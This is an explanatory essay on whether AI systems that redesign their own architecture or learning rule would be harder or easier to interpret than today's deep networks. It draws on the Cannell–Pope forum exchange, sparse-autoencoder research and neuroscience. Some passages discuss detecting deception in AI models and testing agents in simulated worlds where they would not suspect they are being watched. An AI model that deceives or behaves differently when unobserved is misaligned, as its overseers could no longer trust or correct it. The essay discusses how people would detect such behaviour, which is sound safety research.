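# Whether self-optimizing AI systems would be easier or harder to interpret than today's deep networks

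## What self-optimizing and interpretable mean here

A self-optimizing AI system changes its own architecture, learning rule or code to perform better. People still do most of that work for today's systems. Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out what a system computes and use that knowledge to predict or change its behaviour. Deep networks, the technology behind chatbots and image recognisers, are hard to interpret. Their developers can inspect every number inside them but mostly cannot explain why they gave one answer rather than another. Researchers disagree about whether systems that design themselves would be harder to interpret, easier or about the same. The question matters partly for safety. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully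 predict harmful behaviour, and that outside observation is least reliable for detecting deception.

The question in this form comes from a December 2021 exchange on the web forum LessWrong. In *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021), Jacob Cannell predicted that meta-optimization (optimizing the learning process or the architecture, not only the weights) would take over from human designers within the decade. The first consequence he listed was that interpretability would fail, chiefly because such systems would change faster than people could practically study them. Quintin Pope, who had recently published *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* (2021), replied that self-optimizing systems might even be easier to interpret, since they would form specialised parts and people could train them to be readable. Cannell then said he had been exploring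 something of a worst case. They differed partly in their forecasts of how such systems would behave and partly in how much work they assumed interpreters could put in.

### How people make a deep network

A deep network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For a whole layer this comes to

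$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the constants, and ReLU the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Transformers, the architecture of most present language models, add a mechanism that moves information between words, but they too are mostly large tables of weights.

People choose the architecture, meaning how many layers there are and how they connect. They also choose the learning rule, which is nearly always some version of gradient descent. The network produces outputs for a batch of training examples, and a loss function $L$ turns its errors into a single number. Calculus then gives, for every weight $w$, the direction in which a small change would lower $L$, and the rule moves each weight a short step that way:

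$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $\eta$ the size of the step. After enough repetitions over enough data, the network recognises dogs or completes sentences. Nobody writes the weights, and nobody plans the computation that they add up to. Amodei borrows a phrase for this from Chris Olah, one of the first researchers to study the insides of networks systematically: such systems are "grown more than they are built".

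Cannell recalls that computer vision researchers designed feature recognisers by hand until networks that learn their own features displaced that work in the 2010s. He found that the two large components people still designed were the architecture and the learning rule. A self-optimizing system in his sense would design both itself.

### Features, circuits and polysemantic neurons

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron that fires for cars in a middle layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The weights show that this neuron responds when wheel detectors fire at the bottom of the image patch it covers and window detectors fire at the top. Wheel, window and car are *features*, properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. The detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them form a *circuit*, a set of connected units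 that carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers can test whether they understand a circuit by predicting what will happen when they edit a weight.

The next layer is harder to interpret. It has no pure car neuron, and the car signal goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Elsewhere in InceptionV1, a single neuron fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and it isn't detecting some subtle trait they share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called *polysemantic*. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to follow because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

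Olah and colleagues favour the explanation that training mixes features in this way because it saves neurons. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Later layers can still tell the signals for cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. They call this *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced it in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were present in most inputs, but stored more, with some interference, when each feature was rare.

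The best-known tool for undoing the mixture is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of a layer as a sum of a few items from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the activity of the layer's neurons, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training lowers the squared reconstruction error and penalises the total size of the $f_i$, so that nearly all of them are zero at any moment, which is what "sparse" means. In the layer with InceptionV1's dog neurons, we would hope to recover one direction for dogs and a separate one for cars.

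In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the part they studied. One of those neurons fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the run they examined most closely, they extracted 4,096 features from the 512 neurons and argued that the typical feature was interpretable. TheyChose the number of features beforehand, so it is not a finding about the model, and in other runs it ranged from 512 to 131,072. They left open whether the model is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

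### How much people could explain in 2026

Researchers understand only a small part of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and nobody seems to have a reliable percentage. Amodei reported that his company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model of 2024, and guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more. If that guess is right, the company had found three percent of the features at most. It had also traced some circuits, including one in which a "Texas" feature activates before the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers had found only a small number of such circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

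Work from 2026 has improved interpretability tools, but they still don't fully explain what a network computes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a network's weights, rather than its activity, into simpler components and graphs how strongly each one influenced the others. The graph doesn't show what function connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. The researchers call their explanations incomplete. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a short rule about the text predicts when a single weight is active. Such rules worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in small models trained to have mostly zero weights, but for almost none of the weights in ordinary dense models, where most weights are nonzero. This is a hard test, and a dense model can fail it and still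 have readable features spread across many weights. Even when a weight passes, the rule predicts only when it is active and doesn't explain what it computes.

A self-optimizing system could be harder to interpret than present networks, but people already struggle to understand those networks.

### What changes when a system optimizes itself

"Self-optimizing" covers very different arrangements, which pose different problems for interpretability. They are best sorted by what the optimization changes.

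| What changes | How | What an interpreter has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, during use | The system goes on learning after release | Check that earlier findings about features still hold |
| Architecture | A search procedure adds, removes or rewires layers and modules | Locate the parts afresh |
| Learning rule | A learned procedure replaces gradient descent | Work out the new rule, perhaps without gradients to help |
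| Program around a model | The system edits its prompts, tools, memory or control code, with the weights fixed | Read the new code and text |
| Successor model | AI agents acting as researchers design and train another model | Start on a new network |

Cannell remarks in a footnote that every step of gradient descent is already a limited form of self-optimization, because it searches among the circuits that the architecture allows. He envisioned a much stronger form in the future, in which a system reconfigures its architecture and learning algorithm as its data and available computing power change. Changing the learning algorithm could disrupt the many interpretability methods that use gradients to trace an output back to the neurons responsible. Pope conceded in the exchange that if a system altered its optimizer enough, researchers would have to find a substitute for gradients, but he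 also pointed out that neuroscience has never had gradients to work with.

When a system edits the program around a model, the new code may be easy to read while the model it calls remains as opaque as before, so the combined system can look more readable than it is. When a system designs a successor model, "self" applies only loosely, because the result is a different system. *Recursive self-improvement* is the special case in which each improvement helps to produce the next, as when a model designs a better designer. An architecture search that runs once and stops is self-optimization, but it isn't recursive.

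### Redesign with and without understanding

Simon Lermen, who writes on AI risk, separates two things that people now call recursive self-improvement. In the older sense, which he traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 writing, a system knows how its own thinking works and rewrites that algorithm directly. For example, it might notice that its working memory is too small for research and enlarge it. In today's automated AI research, AI agents curate data, tune settings and build training tasks, and they keep whatever raises the score. The network they are improving is as much a black box to them as to human engineers.

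A system that redesigns itself with understanding must have some account of its own workings, and people could at least ask for that account. Trial and error needs only a score, so a long run of successful improvements is no evidence that anyone, human or machine, knows why the result works. Even if an account exists, it may be no use to people. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, raised the possibility that humans can never understand a network trained on a complex task while some future superhuman AI can.

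### The learning rule, the trained network and the record of changes

Interpreting a self-optimizing system can mean understanding the learning rule, the trained network that the rule produced, or the record of the changes along the way. How easy one of these is to understand is a poor guide to how easy the others are. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of a network that can learn to recognise objects and is defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand. After training, the network has millions of weights, and researchers can inspect every one of them but cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

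Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that the information in the weights comes from the world, and much of the world does not compress. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. No such short list is known for Go, and a network that plays Go well reflects the complexity of the game. Engineers have shrunk networks for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, but not easily below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks are no easier for a person to understand. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) uses the theory of algorithms to reach a similar requirement. The full list of a network's matrices describes it completely but explains nothing unless someone can replace the list with a substantially more compact description. Lillicrap and Kording wrote before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models, and they would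 have less reason now to call the inside of such a model completely opaque, but the learning rule is still easier to understand than the network it produces.

Today, people understand the rule that trains a deep network better than they understand the resulting network. Self-optimization can make the rule opaque too, if the new learning rule is itself a trained network. If a search instead finds a rule that fits on a page, people can read the rule, but the network it produces is still hard to interpret, as it is today.

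Self-optimization adds a new thing to interpret, which is the system's record of its own changes. People who design networks leave notes, code histories and published papers. A self-optimizing system might leave a log of every edit, with test scores from before and after. A log of code edits could be easy to read without explaining why any edit helped, and a log of weight updates would contain more numbers than the network itself.

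### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Pope's essay defines interpretability as how easily we can do two things: understand in the abstract the algorithms a system implements, and modify its internal states to influence its behaviour predictably. This definition is reasonable, but "easily" covers two quantities that can vary independently.

Comparisons of interpretability need to account for capability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* plots models by how well they predict text and by the size of the circuit that remains after researchers remove everything a task does not need. Smaller circuits count as more interpretable. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero produces smaller circuits but a less capable model, while making the model larger improves this tradeoff. Researchers can therefore make a model more interpretable by accepting worse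 performance. A three-rule tic-tac-toe player is far more interpretable than a Go network, but that difference is not evidence that the way it was built improves interpretability. A claim that a self-optimizing system is easier to interpret is informative only if the system is known to do the same tasks equally well.

How interpretable a system is also depends on how much effort people put into interpreting it. The findings about InceptionV1, a fairly small network, took thousands of hours of work. In the exchange on LessWrong, Cannell reduced the disagreement to three questions, two of which were how the effort needed to interpret a system grows with its complexity and how much effort people will be willing to make. Pope was counting on a deliberate effort to build readable systems, while Cannell assumed that effort would stay roughly where it was, so they could reach opposite answers even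 if both were right about the systems.

A useful test would compare a self-optimizing system with a human-designed network that scores equally well on the same tasks. Equally skilled people would study each one with the same computing power and time, and the more interpretable system would be the one whose explanations better predict what happens when someone alters its internals. If a system keeps changing, the test must also consider whether people can explain it before the explanation goes out of date. An explanation that takes a month to produce is of little use if the system rewrites the relevant part within a week. This comparison may not be possible for the most capable systems, because self-optimization could reach capabilities that human designers cannot match. People would then have to extrapolate from weaker systems where both versions exist.

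## The case for harder: systems that change faster than people can study them

In *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, Cannell argues that the self-optimizing descendants of today's networks would be "more of a black box, not less". In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones, and he extends this pattern to architectures and learning rules. If a system keeps revising both while it runs, researchers have no fixed object to study. Some steps in this argument are better supported than others.

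### Learned parts replace designed ones

The history is the strongest step in the argument, and others had described it before. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes a recurring sequence. People first try to program a whole system. When that proves too hard, they program some components and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. Once they have enough data and computing power, they let the algorithm learn everything. Computer vision reached that last stage around 2012, and speech recognition and translation went through it too. Architectures had started to follow by the time Clune wrote, when a search algorithm had designed the network with the best result on ImageNet. He proposed automating the architecture, the learning rule and the training environment together.

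Automating learning rules seems to take a great deal of computing. *VeLO* (2022) trained a network to replace the formula that updates another network's weights, and its researchers expect learned algorithms to replace every hand-designed component in time, from the loss function to the training curriculum. They also report that this training took about 100 million times more computing than most supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). People can do the training once and reuse the rule many times, but a system that repeatedly redesigned its own rule would need a search method that used far less computing. The history therefore supports occasionally replacing a designed part with a learned one, but Cannell's argument needs continual replacement, and there is much less evidence for that.

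### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

Cannell thought a self-optimizing system might discard human designs altogether, and his example was the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating 100,000 games between strong amateurs (Quanta Magazine, 2017). AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that it beat the version that had defeated a human champion by 100 games to 0. Cannell admits he would have bet against this.

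He compares it to an attack on Bitcoin in which computing becomes so cheap that someone can profitably recompute the whole transaction history instead of adding to it. Meta-optimization might redo the history of network design in the same way, and much of what interpretability researchers know about present architectures would then be useless. He also argues that the space of possible circuits lacks most of the real world's complexity, which makes it more like Go or chess, where specialised programs overtook people long before programs could match people at everyday tasks.

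I don't want to overstate the parallel, as Cannell himself didn't: a footnote adds that "quite possible" is not the same as inevitable.

AlphaGo Zero discarded human knowledge of how to play Go, but people still designed its network and training procedure. The result of a Go game is known as soon as it ends, whereas scoring a learning rule means training networks with it, which helps to explain why *VeLO* took so much compute to train. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard elements of human Go strategy along with new ones, even though DeepMind (2017) described it as free of the limits of human knowledge. A system that discarded human designs might likewise reinvent some of them, and interpreters would recognise those parts.

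### Why change makes a system harder to interpret

Clune and Cannell both expect self-optimizing systems to be harder to interpret, but for different reasons. Clune argues that people who assemble an AI piece by piece would know more about what each module learns and why, while an automatic process is more likely to produce a very large black box. He questions how much this matters, since hand-designed networks may become so inscrutable as they grow that any extra opacity makes no difference. He expects people to understand such systems eventually, but perhaps only after many years, and he thinks safety depends most on understanding them around the time they first become very powerful.

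In the comments under his post, Cannell says that the difficulty is in analysing an architecture that changes rapidly and may be spread across several organisations, rather than in decoding a static one. He calls interpretability promising if AI ends up resembling the brain. He expects it to fail only in the worst case he said he had been exploring, where meta-optimization makes AI much more complex than the brain and too complex for the tools people can afford.

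Suppose a system has 10,000 parts, a team explains 100 of them a month, and the system rewrites 10 percent of its parts every month. The number of explanations that still hold levels off at 1,000, where the team gains 100 a month and loses 100. If the system rewrites half its parts every month, the number levels off at 200, or 2 percent of the system. To explain more of the system, the team has to work faster or find explanations that survive the rewriting.

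Some explanations survive ordinary training, which constantly changes the weights but leaves the architecture and learning rule alone. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied attention heads, the units that move information between words in a transformer. They used copies of language models saved over the course of training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one task, the model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that signal to direct attention to the remaining name, and a last group copies that name into the answer.

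In a model with 160 million parameters, one of the copying heads started copying after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the sequence of steps stayed the same, so a description of the steps would have remained correct even after an explanation naming the heads became outdated. This is good evidence that constant change still leaves something to study. But Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm's stability on only one simple task and in one family of models, and they thought results might well differ on harder tasks. A system that rewrites its learning rule could also arrive at a new algorithm instead of moving the old one to new heads.

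Rebuilding a network from scratch changes its internals more. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared copies of the same architecture trained from different random starting weights. Attention heads in the middle layers matched worst between copies, and the mismatch was greater in deeper models. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads also mattered more to the model's function than neighbouring heads. Interpreters would therefore have to find important parts again if a system rebuilt itself, even if its design stayed the same. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was comparatively stable. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, also made the heads substantially more stable, so developers have some control over how much changes when a network is rebuilt.

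### Complexity, cost and budget

Cannell expected complexity to grow hyperexponentially under recursive self-optimization, meaning that its doubling time keeps shrinking. He thought the cost of interpretation would probably grow exponentially with complexity for as long as the work needs humans, and that people's willingness to pay would not change enormously. Systems would then evolve faster than people could understand them, which he thought was perhaps a decade or more away, but not a century.

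In an example with invented numbers, a system's complexity doubles every six months, the effort needed to explain the whole system grows as complexity to the power 1.5, and the effort available doubles every year. After three years, complexity has grown 64-fold, the effort needed has grown 512-fold ($64^{1.5}$), and the effort available has grown 8-fold. A team that could explain the whole system at the start can now explain one sixty-fourth of it.

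| Invented assumptions | Complexity after 3 years | Cost | Budget | Affordable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1.5, budget doubles yearly | ×64 | ×512 | ×8 | falls 64-fold |
| Exponent 1, budget doubles yearly | ×64 | ×64 | ×8 | falls 8-fold |
| Exponent 1.5, budget doubles every 4 months | ×64 | ×512 | ×512 | unchanged |

If complexity doubles every $c$ months, the budget doubles every $b$ months, and cost grows as complexity to the power $\alpha$, the affordable share $s$ after $t$ months is

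$$s(t) = s(0) \cdot 2^{\,t/b \,-\, \alpha t/c}.$$

The share holds steady when $b = c/\alpha$, which here is $6/1.5 = 4$ months. At that rate, if the budget paid only for people, a team of ten would have to grow to more than 5,000 in three years. Cannell concluded that interpreters would have to hand the work to AI systems they already trusted.

His own forecast is bleaker than any row of the table, because under hyperexponential growth $c$ keeps shrinking, and a budget with a fixed doubling time eventually falls behind no matter what the exponent is. He also left it unclear whether cost would grow exponentially over time or with complexity, which makes an enormous difference. If cost doubled with every added unit of complexity, a system that went from 1 unit to 64 would cost $2^{63}$ (about nine billion billion) times as much to explain.

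### What researchers have measured about cost

Cannell didn't measure how the effort of interpreting a system grows, or define complexity in a way that anyone could measure. When Pope pointed to a DeepMind analysis of what the game-playing program AlphaZero had learned about chess, Cannell replied that the issue was how the effort needed for such an analysis would grow with self-optimization and more computing. This is a fair question, but it isn't evidence that the effort would grow steeply.

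In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on increasingly large models that shared GPT-4's architecture. With the number of features active at once fixed, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly with autoencoder size than it did for smaller models. On GPT-4, the amount of text needed to finish training an autoencoder with $n$ features grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. If the computing per token grows in proportion to $n$, total computing grows as about $n^{1.65}$.

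That is close to the invented exponent of 1.5, but it relates computing to the size of the tool, whereas Cannell's claim relates human effort to the complexity of the system. The tool was also far from complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing. Even with a complete list of features, researchers would still have to explain what the network does with them.

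Part of the effort may be due to the tool. A sparse autoencoder treats each feature as a single direction, but a network may represent some properties along a curve or a surface. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models how an autoencoder divides its capacity among such shapes, to examine whether they could make it scale badly. An autoencoder might spend more and more of its features on one common curve and miss rare features elsewhere. A tool that represented the curve as one object could do the same job with fewer features, and the effort required would grow more slowly.

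Tigges and colleagues found that circuits for the same simple tasks contain more components in larger models. Across four tasks, the correlation between circuit size and model size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Yet on the task with the two names, the larger models used much the same algorithm as the small one. Interpreters who have already studied a small model might therefore spend more time locating the parts of a large one but less time working out what they do. These results make it plausible that the effort of interpreting a model rises with its size, but none of them gives an exponent for that rise in human effort, and none comes from a system that changes its own architecture.

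The budget is no better established. Pope thought people did little interpretability work because they believed it wasn't feasible, had poor tools and lacked a shared framework that newcomers could start from. If he was right, early successes would attract more money and people, so spending would depend partly on the research's progress.

### Whether architectures would keep changing

Pope also doubted that a self-optimizing system would change its internals as quickly or as often as Cannell supposed. His main evidence was the brain, whose architecture varies so little across species that an expert on human brains can easily adapt to studying squirrels. Cannell replied that brains already change their internals faster than Pope implied, and that wiring and limited volume constrain them in ways that hardly apply to software. A network on an ordinary computer can enlarge its layers, add modules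 or train one module to imitate another. Cannell only outlined his reasons for this premise, the most important one, because he said he could not fully justify his view on a public forum.

They also drew different lessons from the history of deep learning. Pope observed that most advances remove obstacles for gradient descent and few add complicated machinery. In Cannell's partly similar account, architectures grow more elaborate until a simpler, more general one, such as the transformer, displaces them. But he thinks a simpler human design lets the optimizer explore complexity that no human could design. Both can be right, because Pope is describing the architecture and Cannell is describing what training produces inside it. A simple, stable architecture lets researchers keep using the same interpretability tools, even if what the network learns becomes harder to explain.

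Pope expected architecture search to settle into a few clusters of designs that perform well in particular domains. Cannell answered that the search would shift to networks that learn to generate other networks' architectures. That is possible, but a more powerful search need not produce more variety. If a few designs work much better than the rest, a better search will find them sooner and be less likely to move away from them.

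Cannell later moved towards this position. In September 2022 he published *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, which predicts that human-level AI "will not be mysterious and alien" because deep learning and evolution are converging on the same efficient designs. He still expects systems to search over architectures as they learn, but describes the results as largely convergent. He also argues that the memory limits of graphics processors strongly constrain which designs are practical, which weakens his earlier claim that software escapes the constraints on brains.

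He was still concerned about cost in the 2022 post, which proposes testing AI agents in simulated worlds where human judges could inspect the agents' minds directly. He thought that even with familiar architectures and good tools, probing nearly every important decision might be too expensive, and he preferred to design the worlds so that the agents would have no reason to think anyone was testing them.

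## The case for easier: specialised parts and deliberate effort

If AI systems come to resemble the brain, as Cannell predicted in 2022, it matters how easy brains are to interpret. Pope thinks they are surprisingly easy. In *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, he argues that people can therefore build capable systems that are much more interpretable than today's. He extended the argument to systems that design themselves in his exchange with Cannell.

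### Alien AIs and 1960s tools

Pope imagines that an alien gives us a collection of AI agents, with intelligence ranging from about a rat's to about a person's. They use something like neural networks, but the alien's design principles are nothing like ours, and the alien made no effort to make the agents interpretable. A research community has a few decades to study them. Signals inside the agents can run forwards, backwards or in loops. Each agent learned from different data, which is no longer available, and nobody can copy an agent, pause it or rerun it on another input. To see inside an agent, researchers have to open its hardware and insert at most ten electrodes, and every operation might break it. The electrodes are much larger than the circuits, so they record or influence only the average activity around them. The researchers also have no technology from after the 1960s.

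Pope's agents are really brains, and in 1953 researchers found places in rat brains that correspond to the reward signal. These places are much the same from one rat to the next, and a current through them makes a rat seek more of the current. Anyone who judged by progress on artificial networks would probably have predicted that researchers could not find such places in the agents' hardware.

The sources support this history. The Society for Neuroscience's *Peter M. Milner* places the discovery in 1953, in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. Olds and Milner published it in 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. The discovery was partly luck, since Olds says in his own account, preserved in HedWeb's *James Olds*, that they had planned to explore an area that controls sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical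 Memoirs* (1999), Olds placed a rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst.

Pope also reports that Robert Heath found similar effects in humans in 1963 and that reward stimulation works in every vertebrate tested. He says researchers have reversibly disabled learned fear in mice, cured some cases of treatment-resistant depression, and reconstructed images from brain activity, though badly.

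Evolution did not select brains for being easy to study. Pope concludes that capable and interpretable designs must exist and be easy to find, and that people who deliberately look for them should do better than evolution did. This is a reasonable argument that such designs exist, but weaker evidence that they are common. Vertebrates inherited their reward systems from shared ancestors, so the similarity between species is closer to evidence that evolution succeeded once than that it succeeded many times.

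Olds and Milner could influence behaviour predictably, which is one half of Pope's definition of interpretability, without understanding the algorithm behind it. A commenter on the essay similarly distinguished picking up clues about what a system is doing from understanding it from top to bottom. Pope replied that these are points on one spectrum, since a better explanation covers more of the factors that determine behaviour. Another commenter thought the reward sites were a good example of something coarse that almost matches a human concept, and that ignoring the mismatch in a superhuman AI would be disastrous. Pope answered that if neuroscience's crude methods got so far with brains, artificial networks could be much more interpretable than they are, and that he wasn't proposing to borrow those methods.

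The reward system may also be an unusually easy part of the brain to find. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that sets its goals and reward signals. If that is right, Olds and Milner's electrodes probably reached part of the hardwired system, which would explain why it sits in much the same place in every rat. When developers train a network by reward, they write the reward function themselves or train a separate model to supply it, so they already know where the signal comes from, but they struggle to interpret the network that learned from it.

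### Other explanations for progress on the brain

Pope considers four explanations for neuroscience's success, and they have different consequences for his argument.

The explanation may simply be size, since larger networks that learn from more varied data might need fewer polysemantic neurons. This would help us interpret large human-designed networks just as much as self-optimizing ones.

Pope's argument depends on the brain having a more interpretable design than an artificial network of equal size. He points out that brains have sparse connections, use more energy when computation is widespread, and divide work somewhat consistently between regions. He also suggests that a single biological neuron may represent a concept that would need several artificial neurons. But *A Path Already Walked* (2026) notes that cells in the prefrontal cortex can respond to mixtures of task variables, and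 likens this to superposition in transformers. Any interpretability advantage brains have is therefore more likely to come from how they divide work than from having one neuron per concept.

The results may also be less impressive than they look. Pope accepts that publication bias, cherry-picking and overselling probably account for some of the difference, but doubts they account for all of it. Another possible explanation is that neuroscientists put in more work and were more determined to understand their subject. If effort is the main explanation, their success is little evidence about brain design, but it suggests that more effort would help with artificial networks too.

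It is hard to say whether interpretability or neuroscience is ahead, because researchers in the two fields apply different standards. But in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah says his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, read every weight, switch off or edit any neuron, and generate an input from random noise that shows what makes a neuron fire. His colleagues can study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to an interesting cell. Many artificial neurons are also copies of one another, so early vision in InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons by a generous count, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

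These advantages make Pope's puzzle harder to explain, since researchers with so much better access should be far ahead of neuroscientists. But Olah thinks neuroscientists have only started to understand the brain after decades of research. He judges his own field by whether researchers can read algorithms off the weights, and neuroscientists didn't have to do anything like that to notice that a rat came back for more.

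Neuroscientists also disagree about how much they have achieved. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* defends their methods against a paper that tried them on a microprocessor and reached pessimistic conclusions. It cites neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston and surgeons who evoke profound experiences with tiny currents, but calls the insights incomplete. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, Kevin Mitchell of Trinity College Dublin says the interpretation of many stimulation experiments comes from viewing the brain as a complicated stimulus-response machine, in which each group of neurons drives the next. An experimenter who changes behaviour by stimulating some cells has good evidence that those cells matter, but may still not know what they compute. Another essay in The Transmitter urges the field to accept the brain's complexity and train large models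 on vast amounts of data, which suggests that brains have not been easy to explain.

### Lie detection

Pope was most interested in lie detection from brain activity, because people would like to catch deception in AI systems. He was also least sure of this example. He had expected such methods to be useless, and anything above 60 percent accuracy would have surprised him. He found laboratory studies that claimed as much as 90 percent, which he didn't really believe. Relatively pessimistic studies reported about 75 percent, and one using electrical recordings from the scalp reported 82 percent. But many studies also support the polygraph, which he regarded as useless, and he asked readers to tell him what was wrong with the newer work.

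Even if the lower figure is right, the detector wouldn't be dependable. Suppose a person makes 1,000 statements, 10 of them lies, and the detector is right 75 percent of the time about both lies and truths. It would catch 7 or 8 of the lies and wrongly flag about 250 true statements. Still, it would pick up some information about deception, which is all Pope's argument requires.

Another commenter pointed out that calibration is easy with people, because an experimenter can ask someone in a scanner to tell a few truths and a few lies. Pope guessed that getting a language model to lie reliably would be orders of magnitude harder at first, but that once someone knew how, generating lots of data would be orders of magnitude easier. Good data wouldn't guarantee detecting deception in a more capable system, which might deceive in ways none of the examples cover. *Interpretability will not reliably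 find deceptive AI* disputes the common argument that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems.

### Specialised regions and the cost of wiring

The brain has regions that specialise in vision, hearing and calculating reward, and Pope expects self-optimizing systems to develop specialised parts too. A search over architectures could let different components handle different kinds of problem. An interpreter who knew roughly what a component did would have fewer possibilities to consider when working out what each of its neurons does. The general term is *modularity*, the degree to which a system divides into parts with many connections inside them and few between them.

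Pope thinks present systems mix different kinds of computation because they push everything through one channel. His example in *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* is BERT, a language model in which every layer processes the whole output of the previous layer. He contrasts BERT with a system that would send different parts of an input to different components and let those components communicate. He admits that this system sounds less interpretable at first, but he thinks its components would specialise even if training didn't explicitly encourage it.

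Cannell replied that transformers can already do this. If each row of a table $M$ holds a stored item, then the product

$$Y = AM$$

retrieves items from it. A row $(0, 1, 0)$ in $A$ retrieves the second of three items exactly, and a row $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ retrieves a blend that is mostly the second. A transformer computes $A$ afresh from each input, so the input determines where information goes. BERT is itself a transformer, which makes it an awkward example for Pope. But a network that is able to route information to specialists won't necessarily develop any, so Cannell's reply shows only that routing is not enough.

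Cannell agreed that specialised regions probably make the brain more interpretable, but he doubted that software would develop them for the same reason brains do. Connections in a brain take up space, so it works better when neurons that exchange many signals are close together. On an ordinary computer, a connection is a number in memory, so keeping related neurons near each other has no such benefit. Cannell thought this could change with neuromorphic hardware (chips whose physical layout imitates a network of neurons) or with stronger pressure towards sparse connections, and he counted both as reasons for optimism.

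Physical limits can also help an interpreter by ruling out some algorithms. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints restrict which algorithms a brain could run, so knowing those constraints helps researchers infer the algorithm from measurements of neurons. Software that isn't bound by them leaves researchers more algorithms to rule out, but it still has some physical limits. A model too large for one chip has to move data between chips, which is slower than keeping it on one. A system that optimized its own speed might therefore group related computations, though probably into much larger units than an interpreter would like.

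### Whether fixed wiring matters more than regions

In a separate forum discussion about whether AI is opaque because of its large tables of weights, a commenter who had spent years studying the brain agreed that specialised regions make the brain easier to interpret. He gave the example of the substantia nigra, a small structure that does a specific job in much the same place in every person and even in other species. He considered the brain's limited ability to rewire itself equally important. A person with electrodes in their brain could learn to feel less fear, he thought, but could not hide the same fear by moving the activity somewhere else.

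Someone else objected that more intelligent animals seem to have more undifferentiated, rewirable tissue, such as the cortex. The substantia nigra, a more specialised part, has existed for over half a billion years, mostly in animals that weren't very intelligent. Flexible intelligence might need large areas without fixed jobs, which would limit how modular a capable system could be. The objector only vaguely remembered the evidence on birds and was guessing about octopuses.

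The first commenter answered that people overestimate how flexible the cortex is. He compared a neuron to a house in San Diego with a cable to one neighbourhood in Manhattan. Either end can shift by a few buildings, but the cable can't move to Washington. He expected that if an infant lost half of its prefrontal cortex and gained the same amount of visual cortex, the remaining prefrontal area would grow by perhaps 2 percent, leaving a person with excellent vision and terrible planning. After a stroke, he said, most recovery comes from neurons at the edge of the damage.

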